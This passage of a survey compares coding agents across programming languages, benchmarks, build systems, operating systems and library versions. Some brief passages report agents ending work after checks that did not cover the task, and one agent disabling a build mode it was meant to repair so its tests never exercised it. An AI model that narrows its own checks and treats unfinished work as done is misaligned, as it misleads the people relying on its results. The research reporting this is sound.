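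Go ranks last in SWE-bench Multilingual by more than 20 points, and last for Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-rebench V2, but it is one of the two strongest languages in SWE-bench Pro. C++ is close to the average in SWE-bench Multilingual, but in Multi-SWT-Bench it is below the overall rate in all 12 model-harness combinations that Kusama and colleagues tried.

The columns use different models, but that may not fully explain why they disagree, because one model can also score very differently on different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.2 percent of SWE-bench Multilingual, 52.0 percent of SWE-bench Pro and 25.2 percent of the SWE-rebench V2 sample. The harness and settings varied too, but the 51-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is wider than any gap between languages in the table.

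### How much twelve tasks can show

Some of the disagreement is probably chance. The 69.4 percent for C++ in SWE-bench Multilingual comes from 12 tasks, of which the model solved about 8 per run. If we treat those 12 as a random draw from all the C++ issues that could have been in the benchmark, we can estimate how far the score might be from the model's true success rate. A standard tool is the Wilson interval, which for a solved share *p* of *n* tasks runs between

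(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p* = 8/12 and *n* = 12, the part before the ± sign is 0.827, the part after it is 0.311, and the divisor is 1.320. The interval therefore runs from about 39 to 86 percent. This range includes the score of every other language in the column except Go, which is just below it. C++ could be the model's best language or nearly its worst.

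Rust does somewhat better, with 32 of 43 tasks solved. Its interval of about 60 to 85 percent still includes the solve rates of seven of the eight other languages. The exception is again Go, with 16 of 42 tasks solved and an interval of about 25 to 53 percent. The Go and Rust intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

Li, Yu and colleagues averaged over three separately trained copies of the model. This smooths out differences between training runs, but all three copies attempted the same 12 C++ problems. Their results in C show how unstable scores for such small groups are. A version of the model trained on runs collected without the help of earlier attempts scored 12.2 points lower in C than the main model, though only three of the 300 issues behind either training set were in C. They call their breakdown by language descriptive, which seems right.

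The intervals are also too narrow, because the tasks are not independent. The C++ tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual appear to come from only two projects, the text-formatting library fmt and a library for reading JSON data. An agent that can follow fmt's code will probably solve several of the fmt tasks, and one that can't may fail them all.

Badertdinov and colleagues publish intervals for success rates on their samples of 60 tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5 the intervals are 24 to 48 percent in Python, 18 to 39 in Rust, 16 to 37 in JavaScript, 11 to 28 in Scala and 7 to 23 in Go. Only the Python and Go intervals do not overlap, and the gap between them is about one percentage point. Python has the highest average success rate per attempt, but Rust leads slightly, by 38.3 to 36.7 percent, if a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds.

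### Different projects and different tasks

A language's score also depends on which projects a benchmark includes. *RepoLaunch* lists tasks sampled from earlier benchmarks, which shows how little those benchmarks overlap. The Go tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual come from well-known tools such as the web server Caddy, the website generator Hugo and the infrastructure tool Terraform. The Go tasks from SWE-bench Pro come from four other projects, including the music server Navidrome and the remote-access system Teleport. Deng and colleagues found that every model solved less than 10 percent of the tasks in some projects, while some models solved more than half in others. SWE-bench Pro has only 11 public projects across four languages, so one or two unusually hard ones could decide where a language ranks.

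SWE-bench-Live draws on many more projects, but its filters remove most of the candidate changes. A change can enter the benchmark only if its issue description is clear, the project builds, and at least one test goes from failing to passing. In C and C++, 253 of 2,200 candidates passed the filters (11.5 percent), compared with 138 of 700 in Go (19.7 percent). The changes that passed could be unusually easy or well tested, and to a different degree in each language.

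Even within SWE-bench-Live, the ranking of languages depends on the model. In SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro both did better in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Rust. GPT-5.5 solved 47.5 percent of issues in JavaScript and TypeScript and 28.1 percent in Rust. The four older models did better in Rust. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 37.5 percent in Rust and 9.9 percent in JavaScript and TypeScript.

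The reversal may have occurred because the newer models improved most in JavaScript and TypeScript, or because the newer and older models attempted different tasks. The benchmark has 253 tasks in C and C++, but no whole number out of 253 gives DeepSeek-v4-Pro's score of 24.2 percent. In these languages, all six scores of the two newer models fit a sample of 66 tasks, and all eleven scores of the older models fit a sample of 48.

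*RepoLaunch* concludes that Java appears to be the easiest language and Rust the hardest, based on the best score in each language. GPT-5.5 has the best Java score and Gemini 3 Flash the best Rust score, so this conclusion compares scores from different groups.

Tasks also differ in size across benchmarks and languages. The median fix in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines. SWE-bench Pro leaves out fixes of ten lines or fewer, and its average fix changes 107. In Multi-SWT-Bench, the developers' own tests for an issue average 294 changed lines in C++ and 24 in Python. The C++ projects are also the largest, averaging 994,000 lines, while the Rust ones average 93,000. Kusama and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the low C++ scores. The same figures suggest that Python's lead may be partly due to smaller tasks.

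Some failures that look like language effects are specific to one project. One of the C++ projects in Multi-SWT-Bench is Catch2, a framework for writing tests. For one issue, the agent wrote four tests, and all four passed on the fixed code. But Catch2 also has a test that runs many others together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The four new tests changed that output, so the old test failed. The whole attempt therefore counted as a failure, which could have happened even to an agent with perfect knowledge of C++.

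### What the issue leaves out

As in OpenAI's `get_annotation` example, a correct fix can fail the tests because the issue doesn't mention a name they use. To help prevent this, SWE-bench Pro gives the agent a written list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues removed this information, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9 percent to 8.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7 percent to 8.2 percent. Changing only the task description therefore cut success rates to about a third.

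Badertdinov and colleagues labeled tasks in SWE-rebench V2 that have such flaws, including unstated names and essential information behind a web link. They compared 60 flagged and clean tasks with similar languages and sizes. Given three attempts, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34 percent of the clean tasks and 4 percent of the flagged ones. If developers in one language tend to write tests that depend on unstated details, that language will look harder than it is.

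Agents may do well on Go in SWE-bench Pro and badly on it elsewhere partly because SWE-bench Pro supplies the names that tests call, though this is speculative. In a compiled language, a test that calls a missing function does not compile, and it can stop other tests from running. Python has the same problem with names but is less strict about types. If Go tests often call a project's functions directly, agents would lose many points on small mismatches, many of which SWE-bench Pro prevents.

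Rust's good result in SWE-bench Multilingual is consistent with this explanation. Several of the benchmark's Rust projects, such as the search tool ripgrep and the file viewer bat, are command-line programs. A test can run such a program and compare its output, regardless of what the functions inside are called.

### Fixes that the model has already seen

Public benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that the answers were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Multilingual came out in 2025, so all its fixes were public before the 2026 models were released. Li, Yu and colleagues checked that none of the 300 issues they trained on came from a project in the benchmark, but that check doesn't cover the data the underlying model had already been trained on.

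An agent can also find the answer during the run, because a project's version history may contain the later fix. Ahmad and colleagues searched their recorded runs for commands that inspect this history and discarded the runs where an agent might have used it to find the solution.

Contamination could distort a ranking of languages if models have memorised some projects more than others. Famous projects probably appear in the training data many times, in copies, tutorials and discussions. A benchmark that uses famous projects for one language and obscure ones for another would then favour the first. None of the five benchmarks measures this by language.

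Benchmark designers have tried two ways to avoid testing models on code they saw in training. SWE-bench-Live uses recent fixes, and those from 2026 are newer than any model released in 2025. Deng and colleagues chose public projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code, because they expected AI companies to avoid training on them. They also bought 18 private codebases from startups. GPT-5 at its high effort setting solved 15.7 percent of 276 tasks from the private code. It solved 25.9 or 41.8 percent of the public tasks, depending on the limits on each run. Deng and colleagues take the gap as a sign that company code is hard to navigate, but GPT-5 could also have done better on the public tasks because it remembered the code from training.

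SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, covers only Python, so it cannot be used to compare languages. It also no longer separates strong models well. Ahmad and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9 percent, MiniMax-M2.5 at 80.2 percent and GPT-5.2 at 80.0 percent. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that had never seen the fixes and failed all 82 could score at most about 84 percent, so flawed tasks would account for most of the gap between these scores and 100 percent.

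Deng and colleagues found that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. A high score is also weak evidence of how well an agent will do in another language, since the agents Sharma and colleagues tested had similar scores on the benchmark but very different ones in esoteric languages.

### Model or harness

In SWE-bench-Live, the model mattered more than the harness. Averaged over the six models, SWE-agent solved 29.6 percent of tasks, Claude Code 29.2 percent and OpenHands 27.9 percent. Within SWE-agent, the models ranged from 22.7 percent for DeepSeek-v3.1 to 40.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Changing the harness shifted a model's average over the six language groups by 0.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

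The gap between models may be exaggerated, since the newer and older ones seem to have attempted different tasks. Comparing only models from the same group reduces the gap between best and worst to 5 to 10 points, depending on the harness. That is still larger than the effect of the harness, but not by much.

The harness can matter much more in a single language than across all languages combined. GPT-5.2 solved 22.6 percent of the Java tasks in SWE-agent and 37.1 percent in Claude Code. Some of that gap is probably chance, because the samples are small.

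In Multi-SWT-Bench, the harness mattered more than the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 11.8 percent of the tasks in MSWE-agent, a multilingual version of SWE-agent, and 55.3 percent in MOpenHands, a multilingual version of OpenHands. The four models that Kusama and colleagues ran in MOpenHands all scored between 47.4 and 57.9 percent. In MSWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a test that failed on the buggy code, which is necessary to reproduce a bug, in only about a quarter of the tasks. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands does better because it lets the agent run ordinary commands freely, while MSWE-agent offers a more structured set.

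The ranking of languages also depended on the harness. All four models did best in TypeScript with MOpenHands, but with MSWE-agent, three of them did worse in TypeScript than they did overall. A ranking from a single harness may therefore partly reflect how well that harness works with each language's tools.

A poor match between model and harness can hurt results in other ways. Ahmad and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model that solved 57.1 percent of SWE-bench Multilingual in MSWE-agent and 48.4 percent in MOpenHands. In MOpenHands it got stuck in a loop on 5 to 10 percent of the tasks and ran out of turns. This time MSWE-agent was the better harness, so neither is better for every model and job. If two harnesses both work well with a model, the choice of model will probably matter more than the choice of harness, but an unsuitable harness can lower the success rate more than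 switching to a weaker model would.

### Differences that recur

Python does well in every benchmark that includes it. In Multi-SWT-Bench, it was the only language above the overall rate in all 12 combinations, although TypeScript beat it in five of them. In SWE-rebench V2, it led or tied for first for four of the seven models, and in SWE-bench Pro it was near the top. Python has a lot of public code, and researchers often design their tools for it first. It may also benefit from smaller tasks and projects that models remember better, but these benchmarks can't separate the causes.

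Go does badly more often than any other language that appears in all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it came last for all three versions of the model whose results Li, Yu and colleagues break down by language. On SWE-rebench V2, it was behind Python, JavaScript and Rust for every model except the weakest, gpt-oss-120b. On Multi-SWT-Bench, it was below the overall rate in all 12 combinations. On SWE-bench-Live, it was below average for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro in all three harnesses, but it was one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's two best languages in each.

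These four benchmarks collected their tasks separately, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a few odd projects. It doesn't seem to come from the language's syntax either, since every Go run succeeded in Endoh's Git test and Go was among the cheaper languages. The difficulty probably comes from real Go projects or the way their developers write tests, and the good results in SWE-bench Pro suggest that the tests are worth examining.

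Scala was the weakest language for six of the seven models in SWE-rebench V2, and it also scored low in the one-attempt tests of Ivanova and colleagues. C++ scored low in Multi-SWT-Bench, where its tasks come from very large projects, but reasonably well in SWE-bench Multilingual, where its score is based on 12 tasks.

Success also varies relatively more by language for weaker models. In SWE-rebench V2, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2.4 times as many tasks in its best language as in its worst, and gpt-oss-120b almost 5 times as many. In Multi-SWT-Bench, the ratio was 1.65 for Claude Opus 5 and 15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in MSWE-agent. Deng and colleagues also found in 2025 that the leading models' results varied less between languages and projects than those of smaller models.

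Strong models solve contest problems almost equally well in different languages, but their success on real issues is less even. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 82.5 percent of the Python bugs but only about half of the Java and C++ ones. The tasks differ as well as the languages, so it is unknown how much of that gap would remain if the issues were equally hard.

All five benchmarks also start the agent in a prepared environment, so the scores don't reflect how hard it is to get a project to build, which is one of the largest practical differences between languages.

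## Building and testing a project in each ecosystem

Outside a benchmark, the agent often has to prepare the environment itself before it can test its edits, and in 2025 this was the main obstacle for agents. *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) gave agents 54 everyday tasks, such as colourising an old photograph, each with a Python project that could do the job once installed. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 48 percent. Setup problems, such as conflicting dependencies and missing system libraries, made up 65 percent of the errors of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek V3. This is a share of the failures, although *RepoLaunch* (Li and colleagues) cites it as a share of all cases. Giving GPT-4o up to 30 minutes per step instead of two raised its success rate, which suggests that slow installations were part of the problem.

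### What a build involves

The agent usually starts from a bare Linux system in a container, an isolated environment that it can discard and recreate. Some projects need system libraries that the language's package manager doesn't install. In the Python project Auralis, the audio package `sounddevice` installed correctly but failed on import because the system lacked the PortAudio library. This example comes from *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 904 failed setups by cause.

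Next, the agent needs the right version of the toolchain, meaning the compiler or interpreter and the programs that go with it. For example, version 1.75.0 of Cargo, Rust's build tool, is too old to build Deno, a JavaScript runtime written in Rust. According to *BootstrapAgent* (2026), some repositories don't state the version they need, or give different versions in different files. The agent may then start with the wrong version and spend the rest of the run fixing the resulting errors.

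A wrong version can also go unnoticed for several steps. In one of Li, Lu and colleagues' examples, an agent setting up the data catalogue DataHub installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The installation succeeded at step 7, but the project's web interface failed at step 14 because its build tool relies on an old hashing method that Node 17 no longer supports. Reinstalling the interface's packages would not have helped, because the mistake was installing Node 17.

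The agent then installs the project's dependencies, where most setup failures occur. Missing or conflicting dependencies caused 63.1 percent of the failures that Li, Lu and colleagues classified, compared with 6.3 percent for missing system tools and 4.6 percent for the wrong toolchain. Most of their repositories were in Python, so the proportions may not apply to other languages.

In a compiled language, the agent must also find the commands that compile the code. It must then find the test command and run it on the right files. In one project, the test runner pytest loaded a template with an unfilled placeholder and stopped with a syntax error, though nothing was wrong with the program. Finally, the agent must read the output and work out which tests passed, failed or never ran.

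Agents often stop before the end of this sequence. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeployBench, in which agents have to run an experiment from a research paper. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped after checks that didn't cover the whole task. Superficial checks can be misleading. The paper also cites an experiment in which 90 percent of Python repositories passed a test that looks for missing imports without running the code, but only 38 percent passed when the code actually imported its dependencies.

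### One command or several build systems

For the invoicing program from earlier, `pip install -e .` followed by `pytest` would probably be enough. In Go or Rust, a single command (`go test ./...` or `cargo test`) downloads the dependencies, compiles the code and runs the tests.

Python packages for machine learning can be harder to build than they look because they often contain parts written in C++ or in CUDA, a language for graphics processors, and these parts have to match the installed versions of other libraries. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), agents completed a minimal run without a graphics processor in only 52 to 59 percent of the research projects where such a run was possible.

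A C++ project typically takes more steps. If it uses CMake, the agent installs the system libraries, then runs `cmake -S . -B build` to configure the project, `cmake --build build` to compile it and `ctest --test-dir build` to run the tests. Configuration options can determine which parts of the program, and which tests, are compiled. A project that uses Make or Autotools needs different commands.

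C and C++ projects use a variety of build systems. Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) drew 385 of these projects at random for *Build-Bench* and discarded those that were trivial, written for another operating system or too broken for human experts to build. Of the 148 left, 62 used Make, 60 CMake, 29 Autotools and 14 Visual Studio, and some offered more than one. Ten had no build system. The build instructions for 39 of the 148 were outside the repository, so an agent that read only the project's files would miss them.

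The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced every expected program file for 67.6 percent of the projects. An older agent built only about half of the projects, although it had built 89 percent of a set of famous ones. Most studies of agents use popular repositories, which tend to have better documentation, so their C++ results probably overstate how well agents do on ordinary code.

### RepoLaunch

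The broadest comparison of languages comes from RepoLaunch, the build agent that Li and colleagues at Microsoft used to create SWE-bench-Live. The agent first reads the project's configuration files and picks a base image, a ready-made container with the tools for one language. It then has up to 60 steps and a web search tool to install the dependencies, compile the code and find the tests. A separate verifying agent accepts the build only if most tests pass, including those for the core functions, and otherwise sends it back. People checked 100 accepted builds and found two incomplete.

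In the management stage, the agent reduces the history of commands to the few that rebuild the project after an edit. It also writes a small program that turns the test output into a list of passed, failed and skipped tests.

The table shows the results with GPT-5 at medium effort. The third and fourth columns give the share of failed builds due to each of two causes. The cost covers all three stages.

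| | Builds attempted | Build success | Failed on time or memory | Failed to run the tests | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 437 | 92.0% | 25.9% | 17.3% | $1.78 |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 493 | 89.0% | 20.3% | 33.2% | $1.73 |
| C/C++ | 997 | 82.4% | 61.2% | 6.8% | $2.68 |
| Java | 508 | 78.0% | 10.8% | 16.9% | $1.23 |
| Python (older version) | 693 | 76.2% | – | – | $0.66 |
| Go | 300 | 72.3% | 36.7% | 17.3% | $1.39 |
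| Rust | 585 | 72.1% | 22.0% | 15.4% | $1.48 |
| Windows, all languages | 322 | 70.5% | 20.4% | 19.7% | – |

The Python figures come from an earlier version of the tool without the management stage, so they aren't comparable with the rest.

C and C++ projects used the most tokens but didn't fail the most. In the build stage alone, the model read an average of 2.6 million tokens for a C or C++ project and 0.56 million for a Java one. The variety of C and C++ build systems may explain this, since it gives the agent more to read and try. When these builds failed, it was usually because a command exceeded the 30-minute limit or ran out of memory. The agent didn't know how to compile the code in only 4.8 percent of the failures.

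Li and colleagues think that more time and memory would fix most such cases. If they had all succeeded, the build rate would have been roughly 93 percent in C and C++, 82 percent in Go and 78 percent in Rust. The shares are approximate because a language model assigned most of the causes, and its proportions differed from human labellers' by up to 20 percent. The projects were also all popular, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that less well-known C++ code would do worse.

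The low rates for Go and Rust are surprising, given how simple their commands are. They are low partly because RepoLaunch requires most tests to pass, and a project can compile without meeting that condition. In Go, 8.6 percent of the failures were projects whose tests needed a database or a container service. In Rust, 17.6 percent of the failures were projects whose code was already broken at the chosen point in their history, which no agent could have fixed without editing the source.

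Projects that look as if they need only a single command sometimes need more. Li and colleagues found that projects they could build with something like `make` or `go test -v` cost only about $0.15, compared with an average of about $1.70, but about a third of them still hit an error along the way. In a separate test on 27 Go projects, Railpack, which uses fixed rules instead of a language model, built 12, while RepoLaunch built 22.

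Running the tests was the main problem in JavaScript and TypeScript, where it caused a third of the failed builds. In the management stage, the most common failure was in writing the program that interprets the test output. Across languages, its share of failures ranged from 37 percent in Rust to 64 percent in C#.

Across five size bands of 75 repositories each, the smallest and largest projects had the highest build success rates and the lowest costs. Li and colleagues suggest this is because small projects are simple and large ones are well maintained. They also attribute the timeouts to large projects, so size probably has opposing effects on build success.

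### Instructions, base images and newer models

RepoLaunch gives the agent written instructions for building and testing in each language. Li and colleagues measured how much the instructions and the base images help by removing one at a time. On 152 Linux tasks, RepoLaunch built 78.9 percent of the projects in 25 steps with both, and 67.1 percent in 31 steps when it started from plain Ubuntu. On 200 Windows tasks, the rate fell from 60.5 percent to 46.0 percent without the base image and to 52.5 percent without the instructions.

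The effect of the instructions on Linux is unclear because the paper reports a build rate of 72.3 percent without them, but the count beside it, 86 of 152, works out to 56.6 percent. The instructions helped in the management stage on both systems, probably because they explain how to make each test framework write its results to a structured file.

Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 5 raised the specialised harness's build rate on the 152 Linux tasks from 78.9 to 90.8 percent. The same change raised the rate for SWE-agent, a general harness with no special features for builds, from 62.5 to 81.6 percent. SWE-agent with the newer model therefore did slightly better than the specialised harness with the older one, but it was 9 points behind when both used Sonnet 5.

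Li, Lu and colleagues report a similar figure for HerAgent, which groups setup commands into blocks and can go back to the last block that worked. With GPT-5.4, it set up 90.7 percent of 54 repositories across seven ecosystems in at least one of three attempts. The success rate in each round of attempts was only 69 to 76 percent.

HerAgent also has to repeat the finished setup in a clean container. When Li, Lu and colleagues stopped it from saving its repairs to the setup script, its success rate fell to 25.9 percent. An agent can get a project running on one machine through improvised fixes without recording the steps needed to run it on another.

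### Windows

RepoLaunch built 70.5 percent of the Windows projects, compared with about 81 percent across the six Linux groups other than Python. The difference may not be due to Windows alone, because the Windows machines had 16 GB of memory each, while the Linux machines had 1 TB. But the agent was allowed 90 steps on Windows and only 60 on Linux. On Windows, failures to install dependencies were about as common as timeouts, at 20 percent each.

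Agent tools are also less developed for Windows. SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code couldn't run in Windows containers, so Li and colleagues wrote their own harness, Win-agent, with a similar set of tools. They tested six models on real issues specific to Windows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, resolving 30.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 26.7 percent. All six scores are consistent with a sample of 60 tasks. If that was the sample size, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 18 issues and GPT-5.5 solved 16, a gap too small to rank them.

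Five of the six models did worse on Windows than they had in SWE-agent on Linux. GPT-5.5 dropped from 40.0 to 26.7 percent, while Sonnet 4.5 rose slightly, from 28.4 to 30.0 percent. The fixes seemed fairly easy to Li and colleagues, and often involved changing a file path or shell command to the Windows form. But agents failed to run the code or reproduce the bug more often than on Linux, even though the environment was already built.

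### Moving code between operating systems

Some projects have to work on both Linux and Windows, and an agent that can run only one of them can't check the other. Jin, Li and colleagues tested this in *OS-Bench* (October 2026) with 140 tasks from 111 projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust. They ran each project's tests on both systems to find lines that ran on only one. After checking that these lines were specific to that system, they removed them and asked an agent to restore the missing support. A task counted as solved only if the tests then passed on both systems.

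Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands solved the most tasks with Linux as the target, 24 of 91 (26.4 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol in Win-agent solved 10 of 49 (20.4 percent) with Windows as the target.

GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code produced 50 changes that passed on Linux, but only 22 of them also passed on Windows, the original system. The agent was told only to make the tests pass on Linux and had no access to Windows. The drop is therefore better evidence of the risk of testing on one system than of how an agent would perform if told to keep the code working on both.

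Success varied widely by language. Rust accounted for 18 of the 24 tasks that Opus 4.8 solved in OpenHands. No combination of model and agent solved more than 15 percent of the Go tasks targeting Linux, or any of the seven C and C++ tasks. Agents also did badly on Go in most benchmarks of real issues, but the Go tasks in this benchmark involved more code than the Rust ones, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of language.

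Jin and colleagues examined 35 failed Linux runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code. In 18, the agent left at least one file with missing behaviour untouched. In 19, its own checks skipped tests or build modes that the benchmark required. In the C++ library simdjson, for example, the agent turned off one of the build modes it had to repair when testing its change, so the 108 tests it ran never covered that mode.

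## Library versions and changed interfaces

After building a project, an agent still has to write code that works with the project's library versions, which are often old. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) examined about 70,000 dependency files from public Python projects for *LibEvoBench*. Developers had pinned versions of the machine learning and scientific computing libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy from nearly the whole release history of each.

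### How models mix up versions

Training data mixes many versions of a library, so a model tends to write the calls that appeared most often in that data, regardless of which version the project pins.

Cipollone and colleagues tested recent models for this, without tools or extended reasoning. They compared 29 releases of the three libraries and separated the functions that never changed from those added, removed or altered. The models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and list a function's parameters from memory. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on unchanged functions and 86.1 on changed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4, and Gemini 3 Flash 87.8 and 78.5. The gap was widest for the newest releases, perhaps because less public code uses them.

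The models filled in the missing call correctly 10 to 20 points more often when given a description of the intended function. Adding the pinned version number to that description changed some answers but did not measurably improve accuracy. When the models listed parameters from memory, generally 6 to 14 percent of their answers belonged to another version of the library.

An agent can look up documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it does so only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. If a familiar call still runs in the pinned version, no error appears and the agent has no reason to check. They did not test agents, so it is unknown how often this happens.

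### Four ways to get the version wrong

| Failure | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing call | Using `append` in the data library pandas after it switched to `concat` | An error when the line runs, or when a typed language compiles |
| Deprecated call | Setting `bw` on a violin plot in Seaborn 0.13.0, which wants `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` | Usually a warning |
| Silent change in behaviour | A function with the same name and parameters that now returns a different value | A test that checks the value |
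| Incompatible set of versions | Two libraries that need different versions of a third | An error during installation |

Maintainers often deprecate a call before they remove it, so it still works but new code shouldn't use it. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models use such calls. They scored each answer to 82 Python tasks twice, accepting deprecated calls that still worked under a lenient rule and rejecting them under a strict one. When writing new code, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved 30.5 percent of the tasks under the lenient rule and 22.0 percent under the strict one. When adapting existing code to other library versions, it solved 64.6 and 42.7 percent. This means 18 of its 53 working adaptations contained a deprecated call, probably because many of those calls were already in the original code. All 18 would pass ordinary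 tests, but they could break at a later upgrade.

Changes that cause no error are harder to notice. Suppose the invoicing program from earlier imported `to_cents` from an outside library, and a new release rounded exact halves to the nearest even digit. The program would still build and run, but a total of 90.045 would become 90.04 instead of 90.05, and only a test with an exact half would catch the change.

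Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) studied a similar case in *EA-Graph*, in which one value in a lookup table changes and everything still compiles. Earlier checks of any code that reads the value are then out of date. In their small generated projects, a typical update affected about 17 of 96 behaviours, but a search for everything that used a changed file flagged about 88. An agent that rechecked everything flagged would therefore waste most of its effort.

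### A Bessel function in PyTorch 1.10

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries. Each problem names a library version, and hidden tests run the answer in that version. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training, and the difficulty is in choosing the interface that matches the version named.

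One problem is to compute the modified Bessel function of the first kind, order 0. The solution should use PyTorch's own special functions if the specified version has them, and another library if it doesn't. The specified version is PyTorch 1.10, where `torch.special.i0` computes the function directly. In older versions, the solution is to call SciPy's `scipy.special.i0`.

A coding assistant called Zencoder searched the web several times but found no page that confirmed whether PyTorch 1.10 had the function. It then wrote the function itself, in about twenty lines. For values of *x* between −15 and 15 it added up the terms of a standard series. For larger values it used the approximation

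I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx).

The exact value is this expression multiplied by 1 + 1/(8x) + 9/(128x²) plus smaller terms. The assistant left out the 1/(8x) term, which is 0.00625 at *x* = 20, so its answer was about 0.6 percent too low. The hidden test compared the result with SciPy's at 20 and allowed an error of about 0.001 percent, so the solution failed. Misra and colleagues suggest adding the 1/(8x) term, but that would still leave an error of about 0.02 percent.

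The assistant should have checked the installed library, because web pages about a library often don't say which release added a function. In a sandbox with PyTorch 1.10, the Python expression `hasattr(torch.special, "i0")` would have shown immediately that the function exists. The published part of the assistant's log shows only web searches. In a real project, someone would also have had to maintain twenty lines of numerical code that one library call could replace.

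### Scores from the GPT-4o era

In Misra and colleagues' tests, the best models of mid-2025 solved about half of the problems in one attempt. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.2 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0, GPT-4o 49.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8. Problems about newly added features were the hardest, and those about changes in behaviour were the easiest, with success rates of 55 to 65 percent. These rates are weak evidence of how well agents handle silent changes in a real project, because each problem was built around one known change, whereas an agent doing maintenance usually has to discover that a change exists.

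Wu, Chen and colleagues made the task harder by fixing the versions of several libraries at once. Their benchmark, VersiBCB, covers 36 Python libraries in 601 combinations of versions. DeepSeek-V3 solved 88.4 percent of HumanEval+, a test of ordinary short functions with no version constraint. On VersiBCB, it solved 23.9 percent of the tasks when it wrote new code and 66.2 percent when it adapted working code from another set of versions. The higher score for adapting code is encouraging for maintenance, where the agent nearly always starts from working code.

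*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow documentation that contradicts what they learned in training. It tested 11 models on 270 changes made to eight Python libraries since December 2023. All the models were trained on older data, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini. When the models received only a short description of a change, a quarter of their answers did not reflect it. Of the answers that did, 42.6 percent ran without an error.

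These scores are mostly of historical interest, since labs have replaced almost all of these models. LibEvoBench suggests that newer models have learned far more about individual versions, but it tests recall and single calls, while the older benchmarks run whole functions. The remedies tried in the older studies are more likely than the scores to apply to newer models.

### What documentation and running the code recover

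The table shows how much each kind of help raised success rates. The rows use different tasks, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Help | Source | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right documentation, in the prompt | Ashik and colleagues | Average of 11 models | 42.6% | 66.4% |
| Documentation found by a search program | Misra and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
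| Documentation found by a search program | Wu, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 15.2% |
| The error message from one test | Misra and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| A sandbox for an agent with web search | Misra and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7% | 55.3% |
| A sandbox for an agent with web search | Misra and colleagues | GPT-4o | 25.4% | 50.0% |

Documentation helped most when the researchers supplied the right page themselves. Even then, about a third of the answers in Ashik and colleagues' study failed to run. The models did worst with functions that had kept their name but changed their parameters, where 58 percent of answers ran, compared with 77 percent for replacements of deprecated functions. A model trained on thousands of examples of the old parameters may keep using them even when the documentation shows the new ones. Asking the models to reason first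 and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall share of answers that ran to about 74 percent.

The search program that Misra and colleagues built retrieved only about half of the relevant documents. Retrieved text can also mislead the model. In one VersiBCB task, the model had to compute two statistics, skew and kurtosis, but with retrieved examples in its prompt, it computed skew twice.

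GPT-4o solved 49.1 percent of the GitChameleon problems in a single attempt, but only 24 to 34 percent as an agent with web search and no way to run code. Web search may have lowered the score, though the agent harness differed in other ways that could also explain the drop.

Running code in a sandbox with the right library version gave large gains. GPT-4.5, for example, had to compute the exponential of each matrix in a batch with SciPy 1.8.1. It passed the whole batch to `expm`, which accepts only one matrix at a time in that version. After an error showing that SciPy expected a square matrix, the model processed the matrices one by one and passed on its second attempt. The gain from a sandbox depended on the model and the search tool, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower with a sandbox in one set-up, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

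Access to a terminal doesn't guarantee the gain either. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run commands and browse the web, but it solved 48.8 percent of the problems, the same share the model solved in a single attempt without tools. To benefit, an agent has to install the pinned version of the library and test its code against it, and it may submit its first answer without doing so.

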